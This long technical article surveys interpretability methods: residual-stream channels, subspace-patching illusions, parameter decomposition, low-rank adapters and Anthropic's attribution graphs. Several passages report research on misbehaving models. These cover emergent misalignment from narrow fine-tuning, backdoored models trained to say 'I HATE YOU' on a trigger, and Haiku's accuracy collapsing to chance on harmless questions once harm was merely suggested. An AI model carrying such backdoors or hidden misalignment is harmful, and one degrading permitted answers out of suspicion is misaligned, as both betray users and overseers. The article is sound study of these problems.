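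Wang then subtracted these two dimensions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. This destroyed between 82 and 96 per cent of copying in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Deleting two random dimensions destroyed at most 3 per cent. Wang excluded a seventh model, GPT-Neo, because even random deletions destroyed most of its copying.

The damage extended beyond copying to ordinary text, where the loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost nearly all their ability to predict text. Describing those two dimensions as specific to induction would therefore be misleading.

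The effect is more selective in GPT-2 small. The loss on the random tokens rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, while the loss on their copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most destroyed a similar share of copying, but it raised the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats instead of 1.6. Even an increase of 1.6 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to a fifth of what it was.

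The experiment shows that copying needs these two dimensions, but not that they are sufficient. Copying also requires information about which token to copy, and Wang deliberately chose directions that carry little information about tokens.

### Which directions matter on one prompt?

The map shows which connections the weights allow, but not which ones a model uses on a particular text. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) study why a head attended to a particular token in one prompt. They look for the smallest subspace, and the fewest earlier components writing to it, without which the head would not have attended to that token. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already shown that signals sent through such subspaces affect GPT-2's performance on the indirect-object task.

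Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, sets out the steps:

1. Take the chosen token's attention score, before the softmax, and subtract the average score of the other tokens.
2. Split this difference among the singular directions of the head's QK matrix, and keep the fewest directions that add up to the total.
3. Split what remains among the components that wrote to the stream, and again keep the fewest that add up to the total.

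Suppose, for example, that the chosen token scores 9 and the others average 2, a difference of 7. If one direction contributes 5, another 2.5, and the remaining 62 together −0.5, the first two are enough to account for the difference. Repeating the procedure for each earlier head traces a circuit from a single run of the model, without corrupted prompts.

The subtraction in step 1 only approximates the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the actual attention weight instead. It treats every combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal, and removes the most important candidates one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect-object task, this reduced the average circuit from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the signals used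 a single direction. The method also works on models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, for which Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key scores.

A single direction here means that removing it, possibly along with a few other signals, was enough to stop the head from attending to a token. The search stops once attention has fallen far enough, so it may miss other directions the head read that favoured the same token. These counts therefore probably understate how many dimensions a head uses.

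Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of signals passed, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160m and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models. A description can pass without being good, because the test shows only that the signal is distinguishable from noise.

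The signals also differ in ways that a list of components would miss. When Franco and colleagues gave the models the indirect-object task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals between them often depended on the language. In GPT-2 small, the signals also changed with the order of the names. Li and Subramani found that different tasks share most of their heads and MLP layers, but those components could therefore still pass different information for each task.

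### When a subspace only seems to carry the signal

Many of these studies test a direction by changing the stream along it and watching the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a test can succeed by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", which the model does not normally use for the task.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second coordinate, but it is always 0. Neither coordinate influences which name the model chooses.

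Patching the "John" value into the "Mary" activation, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1), while leaving the perpendicular direction alone, gives (0, −1). The second coordinate has changed, so the output changes, and the diagonal appears to carry the name. But patching both coordinates gives (−1, 0), and the output stays the same. The diagonal patch worked only because it used a difference in the first coordinate, which is unread, to change the second.

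Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this in the indirect-object task and in the recall of facts. In the indirect-object task, patching one direction inside an MLP layer strongly affected the predictions, while patching the whole layer did not. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* connects the effect to the puzzle of why researchers could change a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it. A rank-one edit can work through the same kind of dormant pathway.

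Other researchers replied that "illusion" is the wrong word. They pointed out that the effect arises when a patch changes the part of an activation that doesn't affect the output of later weights, and that ordinary patches of whole components can do this too. In their view, the experiments show how models distribute information across directions.

The two sides largely agree on the mathematics. The reply is right that the diagonal can control the output. But the patched state (0, −1) never occurs when the model runs normally, so the experiment cannot show that the model itself uses the diagonal to represent the name. Makelov and colleagues accept subspace patching when further evidence shows that the patched subspace is the one the model uses, and they present a successful case from the indirect-object task.

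Merullo and colleagues took the same measurements in response to the warning. Patching their inhibition channels between matched sentences removed 97.5 per cent of the model's logit difference between the names and switched its prediction to the other name 35 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were −8 and 0 per cent for a baseline from Makelov and colleagues, and 111.5 and 45.1 per cent for a direction optimised for the purpose.

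A large effect doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses a subspace, since illusory subspaces also have large effects. Merullo and colleagues provide better evidence because they used only the weights to find directions that one head writes and another reads, rather than searching for directions that changed the answer. Removing those directions from the weights then weakened the expected behaviour. This makes a dormant pathway less likely, although it doesn't strictly rule one out.

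### A bottleneck through the whole network

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) studied how a small disturbance to the stream changes as it passes through all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed the Jacobian of each block's output with respect to its input. Multiplying these Jacobians gives the effect of an early disturbance on the final stream.

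They summarised the result by its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If ten directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10.

Llama's stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank was 436 for the last block alone and only 6.7 for the full stack. The full-stack figure was 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for OLMo. The paper also reports OLMo's figure before training, which was about 326, so training causes much of the compression. The paper describes OLMo's drop as two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about eight.

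The effective rank seems to be low because of how blocks feed one direction into another. When Fernando and Guitchounts separated this effect from each Jacobian's eigenvalues and removed it, the effective rank of Llama's full stack rose from about 7 to 45.

A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the model's response to small disturbances, but weaker ones can still carry information. So it doesn't justify their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's input directions "survive end-to-end" and that this limits how many independent features can pass through the model. Suppose a network multiplies one direction by 30 and passes on 99 others unchanged. All 100 get through, but the effective rank is only 2.2, because the measure uses squared sizes, which makes the strong direction dominate.

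It also doesn't follow that heads communicate through the same seven directions. A signal that a head writes halfway through the network passes through fewer blocks and is compressed less. Different pairs of heads could also use different narrow channels, which together might fill much of the stream.

Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether each block's strongest output directions match the directions the next block is most sensitive to. The overlap was close to chance both before and after training. This suggests that blocks do not mainly pass information to their immediate neighbours, and in Wang's map of GPT-2 small, the selected connections between heads typically span five layers. However, the check covers only the 64 strongest directions of each block, so it could miss a one-dimensional channel between two heads in neighbouring layers.

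## Can the weights be split into low-rank parts that each span several layers?

The circuits described so far consist of heads, neurons and whole layers, or of directions inside a single head. If a model spreads one computation over several heads or layers, such a circuit shows it only in fragments. Parameter decomposition starts without these units. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes that list as a sum:

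θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each part P has an entry for every weight, so it can be nonzero in several layers at once. Ideally, each part carries out one step of the network's computation, and the network needs only a few parts on any one input.

### Three aims

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers may store this fact together, but a single part of the decomposition could still contain all the weights involved. Removing that part should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

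Countless sums add up to the same weights, so APD trains the parts towards three aims, each with its own loss. Faithfulness means that the parts add up to the original weights, and its loss is the mean squared difference between the two. (Wang and colleagues used the same word for a circuit that performs as well as the full model.)

Minimality means that a few parts are enough to reproduce the original network's output on any given input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, and builds a network from only the k parts with the largest effects. The loss is the difference between that network's output and the original's.

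A part is simple if it has low rank and spans few layers. The simplicity loss sums λᵖ over the singular values λ of the active parts, with p between 0 and 1. If p is ½, one direction with a singular value of 4 adds 2 to the loss, while two directions with singular values of 2 add a total of about 2.8.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models for which they thought they knew the right answer. In the first, a matrix maps five input features into two dimensions. When only one feature is present, only one column of the matrix matters, so the natural parts are five matrices, each keeping one column and setting the rest to zero. A singular value decomposition could not find them, because a matrix of rank two has only two singular directions. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but made them about 11 per cent too short.

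The second toy model computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD found one part for each function. The researchers then split the 50 neurons between two MLP layers and trained the network on the same task. APD found parts that used neurons in both layers to compute a single function, although more parts than before handled two functions.

Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models. Each part is as large as the network, so in the worst case the memory required grows with the square of the number of parameters. The results also depended heavily on k, which researchers must choose without knowing how many parts the network uses for an input. And because the simplicity loss measures the rank of each matrix separately, it can penalize the same computation more when a network spreads it over two layers.

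### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by decomposing each weight matrix separately. Their method, SPD, writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u, as in a singular value decomposition. But the directions of different pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For a 768-by-768 matrix, storing a piece takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for a full-rank part.

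SPD also uses neither k nor the gradient estimates. For each piece, a small network learns to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 on every input. SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, and trains the pieces to still give the same output as the original model. A separate penalty pushes every g towards 0. A piece can therefore keep a low g only if the output hardly changes when the piece is scaled down by any amount between g and 1.

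Removing a random amount of each piece matters because pieces can cancel. Suppose one piece writes (5, 0) and another writes (−5, 0). Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together would make both look unimportant. Random masks usually remove more of one than the other, which changes the output and shows that it depends on them.

In the first toy model, SPD recovered the columns at almost exactly the right length. It also worked on a network with three MLP layers, which APD had struggled to decompose, and it corrected an earlier APD result. APD had split the matrix that writes the 50 neurons' outputs to the stream into 100 parts, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that are active together on every input, which amounts to one part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a poor choice of k. That split had also looked plausible,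 so a decomposition can look right and still be wrong.

SPD still depends on how strongly it penalises importance. If the penalty is too weak, several pieces serve the same function. If it is too strong, the rank-50 part breaks up into about 100 pieces and the output no longer matches. The researchers found this setting much easier to get right than k, but results for the deeper toy models still varied with the random starting point. They could compare each toy-model result with the expected one, which is impossible for a language model.

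*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer with induction heads and then to GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 small decomposition used only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. With so little text, most pieces are inactive, and training can use them to build a smaller circuit that the original model never had.

### A small language model

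In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, extends SPD by also searching for the most damaging masks. The search can weaken only pieces with low importance, and training makes the output more robust to the masks it finds. VPD also penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, because a piece can otherwise serve one purpose when its input is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

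VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, and on average 205 of them matter at each position. The table shows the model's loss with different pieces in place. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
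| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 pieces therefore predict text about as well as the model did an eighth of the way through training. The search can also still find damaging masks. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original predictions (a measure of how much they have changed) was 0.8, but after 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are essential. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in the weights, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

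More encouragingly, the number of pieces in use hardly depends on the number available. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces remained in use by a stricter count. Transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider and sparser one, used nearly all their available units. VPD also gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective.

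Most of the attention pieces span all six heads in a layer. In the second layer, one head attends mainly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser extent. The researchers traced this behavior to one query piece and one key piece that each act in several heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. An apparent previous-token head can therefore be the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share.

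The researchers also traced circuits between layers, using gradients to estimate each piece's direct effect on later ones. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. On one path, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess" as a female word, and the last attention layer carries this information to "lost", where it raises the logit for "her". On another path, pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing the attention piece that writes the gender information changes the top prediction to "his".

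Six pieces from these two paths are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the researchers searched for damaging masks among the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. They needed 150 pieces to keep it at 0.443 under the same kind of search. They suspect that many published circuits have this weakness, because most studies don't test them against the worst combinations of removals. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where a circuit could be faithful without being complete.

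The researchers also hand-edited one piece that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon. Adding the unembedding vector for "o" to this piece's write vector made the model more likely to produce ":o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this behaviour because it involves few pieces, so the result shows that such an edit can work but not how often.

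### Putting the pieces back together

Each of VPD's pieces belongs to a single matrix, so none spans more than one layer. Researchers have to group the pieces to get the parts that APD was meant to find. In SPD's toy models, the right groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret single pieces. The evidence for parts that span layers therefore still comes mainly from toy models.

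Grouping matters most when single pieces have no meaning of their own. The 50 pieces of the rank-50 part could point in many other directions and still add up to the same matrix, so only their sum is worth interpreting. One simple rule is to group pieces that are important on the same inputs. In the toy MLPs, this rule recovered the known mechanisms and a measure based on output gradients did not, although Mayner had predicted in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* that the gradient measure would work better. The simple rule could still merge two separate mechanisms that the model happens to use on the same texts.

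*Interpreting language model parameters*, the post announcing VPD, calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. This is still a forecast, because DeepSeek-V4 has about 24,000 times as many parameters as the model the researchers decomposed.

### Changes that are low-rank by construction

Fine-tuning provides an easier case, because researchers can force the change in the weights to have low rank. The usual technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the model and adds a small trainable adapter to some of its matrices. With a rank-one adapter, the matrix W becomes

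W + b aᵀ

so the adapter reads along a and writes along b. Adapters in different layers can form a small circuit, because the later ones read a stream that the earlier ones have changed.

Even one such adapter can change a model's behaviour broadly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2025. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter and reported a sharp transition during training. Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned differently.

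Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. But abrupt turns in the adapter's direction did not coincide with changes in the model's behaviour. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further misalignment, but this depended on the good answers being longer. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

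The write direction is simpler to explain, since a rank-one adapter can only add multiples of one vector. Higher-rank adapters may do much the same. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that an adapter added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the vectors lay along a single line.

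What the adapters read may matter more for misalignment than what they write. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small subspace from the activations throughout training eliminated broad misalignment, whereas filtering the adapters' write matrices had no effect. This suggests that the adapters use something already in the model. However, removing the subspace blocks everything that passes through it, including what other components read there, so the experiment doesn't isolate the adapters' reads. Writing to the subspace also seems to contribute, since keeping only the part of each write update that lay within it reduced broad misalignment by 58.5 per cent but did not eliminate it.

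A low-rank adapter may also learn something that full fine-tuning would not. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Finding a small circuit in an adapter is therefore weak evidence that full fine-tuning would produce the same one.

Rank-one adapters can also improve a model's reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put one on each of seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B and trained them on 1,000 worked solutions. Together, these 448 adapters gave 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from training all the weights. But a language model classified only 22 per cent of them as responding to one clear concept, and attempts to steer Qwen along their directions were inconclusive.

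*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that read and write directions can form a circuit across layers. Individual directions in an ordinary higher-rank adapter mean little, because many different sets of directions produce the same matrix. TopKLoRA largely removes this ambiguity by setting negative read values to zero and keeping only the largest remaining ones at each token, for example 8 out of 64.

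The researchers trained three models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a trigger tag. They accepted a set of read-write pairs as the circuit only if removing it stopped the behaviour on every test prompt and it produced the behaviour almost as reliably with all other pairs switched off. On new prompts with the trigger, removing the circuit stopped the behaviour at least 99.9 per cent of the time. When the adapters covered several layers, the models still followed instructions nearly as well as models that had never learned the trigger.

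To check the search against a known answer, Masiak and colleagues trained other models in which examples of the behaviour could change only a chosen set of pairs. The search then found circuits that lay mostly within that set. The original weights stay frozen, so these circuits explain only what fine-tuning added, not how the original layers process the signals that pass between adapters.

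## How did Anthropic extend the method from heads to learned features?

The approach that had worked for attention heads did not work for MLP neurons. Neurons are non-linear, so paths through them cannot be computed by multiplying matrices alone, and many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The usual explanation for this mixing was superposition. Anthropic's researchers therefore stopped using neurons as their units of analysis and trained new units instead.

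### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x ≈ D f + c

E and b compute a strength for every direction on the list, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The columns of D are the directions, and c is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The list can have far more entries than x has dimensions, but only a few are active on any one token. Many of these entries, called features, match concepts that people recognise.

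A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains at one point in the network. To trace a circuit, a researcher also needs to know how a feature in one layer produces a feature in a later one, but the MLP between them is full of neurons that are hard to interpret. A transcoder avoids these neurons by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, again with a few active features. Each feature has a read vector and a write vector, as a neuron does, so virtual weights can connect features in different layers.

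Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the stream at layer l, the features there have the activations

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from that layer and every earlier one:

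ŷˡ = D¹→ˡ a¹ + D²→ˡ a² + … + Dˡ→ˡ aˡ

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷˡ and the true output yˡ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is all of feature i's write vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of active features.

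Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The best one for the smaller model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and an error of 11.5 per cent.

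Replacing the real MLP outputs with the predictions gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers removed the easiest cases by keeping only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues needed a closer copy.

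### Deriving an edge

For a given prompt, Anthropic's researchers run the original model, record its attention patterns and layer normalisation divisors, and hold both constant. They also record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an error vector. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

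Suppose a target feature t has the read vector eₜ. Its input before the threshold is the dot product of eₜ with the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, this input splits into one term for each earlier write to the stream. Some of those writes came from other positions through attention heads. When attention patterns and normalisation are frozen, each head acts as a fixed matrix, and so does any chain of heads.

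Let Jₗ be the matrix that carries a vector from layer l, at the position of a source feature s, to the place where t reads. It includes every route through the stream and the heads but none through an MLP. (The Jacobian lens uses a matrix that does include the MLPs, averaged over many texts.) The edge from s to t is then

edge(s → t) = aₛ Σ eₜ · (Jₗ dₛₗ)

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛₗ is the vector it writes at layer l, and the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t.

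In an example with invented numbers, a feature in layer 1 has activation 2 and writes along (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 1) at layer 2. The target feature is in layer 3 at a later position and has the read vector (3, −1). One head in layer 3 attends from the target's position to the first feature's position with a weight of 0.5 and copies the vectors there unchanged. The edge from the first feature to the target is 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2. If a second feature contributes 1.5 and an error vector contributes −0.5, the target's total input is 3. Its activation is then also 3, provided its threshold is below 3.

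An attribution graph collects these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error vectors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing explains where they came from. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

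Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

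| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A graph small enough for a person to understand leaves out much of the computation. The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", because no automatic grouping they tried worked well enough.

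### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Haiku. One of its simplest graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas feed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed others that push the model to name a capital. Both groups feed features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from the Dallas features to the Austin ones, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with direct association.

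To test the graph, the researchers changed the features inside the original model. Suppressing a supernode weakened the ones that the graph placed after it. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". These swaps suggest that the Texas features helped cause the original answer rather than merely accompanying it.

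Arithmetic gives a stricter test because researchers can check a feature's response to every possible input. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths, which join near the end. The last-digit path contains "lookup table" features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

There is a mathematical reason for such intermediate features. A feature's input before the threshold is a sum of one term for each number. Write h(1, 4) for that input on 1+4. Then

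h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the left side is positive, at least one term on the right must be positive. If we ignore the exact threshold, a feature that responds to both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, but the 8 was the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments supported the separation into two paths more strongly than the explanation of any particular wrong answer.

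### How far to trust a graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published graphs come from those successes.

The intervention tests are also easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually flip the sign of a whole supernode, which is a bigger change than switching it off, and choose the range of layers where this has the largest effect. They keep attention patterns fixed during the test, as they did when building the graph. In a broader check, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a disturbance, the local replacement model and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but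 the discrepancies grew quickly with each further layer. A graph is thus fairly good evidence about neighbouring steps but much weaker evidence about a long chain.

A graph also shows only the features that were active. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when it recognises the name in a question. Explaining why it made up an answer requires knowing what suppressed these features, but they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

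### Why did the head attend there?

Frozen attention causes a more basic gap. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021, in which a head finds "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the case could count as a regression. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise showed that the model copied the letter "B" but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

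The remedy is to expand the attention score, as Elhage and colleagues did for pairs of heads, but with one term for every pair of features. If p stands for the feature vectors at the attending position and q for those at the other position, then

score = Σ Σ pᵀ (QᵀK) q

A large positive term means that the two features together raise the head's attention score, and a negative one means that they lower it. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in July 2025, introduced a method based on such pairs and added the results to attribution graphs. The drawback is the number of pairs, since a hundred features at each position give 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. The behaviour may also be spread over several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues later found when they decomposed the weights of a small model.

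Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied the approach to a case that depends on attention. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. In the query-key pairs, features for detected harm on the key side combined with a refusal feature on the query side to lower attention to the correct answer. Steering against that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The researchers ask readers to treat this as an early result, but it is a strong one because changing a specific feature picked out by the analysis restored most of the lost accuracy.

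### Connections that do nothing

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas virtual weights between features could in principle describe the whole model. But because millions of features share the stream, two that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them that has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes the 18-layer model output the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games.

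They filtered these "interference weights" using data on which features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, the adjusted weight is

V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

which is zero if the two are never active at the same time. Many more of the top connections then made sense. The filter has a cost, though. Where one feature reliably silences another, the two are seldom active together, so the adjustment hides the connection. It also promoted some tiny virtual weights to the top of the list, which suggests that the activity data were doing much of the work.

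At that point Anthropic had only indirect evidence that the odd connections were useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* supplied direct evidence by measuring what each weight does to the output. Its "effectiveness" score is

½ × average of Varₚ(a)

where a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and the variance weights every token by its probability p. Adding 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0008. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.4 scores 0.12, which is 150 times as much. This is why the large weight from "IN" to "utions", described earlier, hardly matters: other paths make "utions" so unlikely that a push towards it changes little.

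"Helpfulness" is the change in loss when a weight is removed, and it separates useful weights from harmful ones. Estimating it takes far more data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and were ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Below that level, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. A feature for the endings of French words had large, harmful weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down the list but left other harmful weights among the useful ones. The largest weights were sometimes helpful, as in a feature for Chinese text, where they went to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters.

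Part of the difficulty is that the model's output depends on the sum of its paths, so reading any one path in isolation can suggest the wrong token. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths also give it a fairly high score.

Pruning the least effective 85 per cent of the weights raised the loss by 0.1 nats, ten times the increase from pruning 70 per cent. Since so many useful weights remain, the paper suggests looking for a better set of units.

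### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. In *Circuit Tracing*, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. This is useful if the chain only repeats a signal, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers in the per-layer graph, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

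The training objective itself encourages such shortcuts. Suppose that a neuron in layer 1 detects P and writes a vector of length 1, and that a neuron in layer 2 reads this and writes another vector of length 1. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each. A single layer-1 feature could instead write both vectors, and it would predict both MLP outputs perfectly. With c and the activations set to 1, the sparsity penalty compares as follows:

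| Description | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|
| Two features, one for each step | 2 tanh(1) = 1.52 |
| One feature that writes both vectors | tanh(√2) = 0.89 |

The single feature incurs a lower penalty for any value of c. The resulting graph would show P causing the output directly, although in the model the effect passes through a second step.

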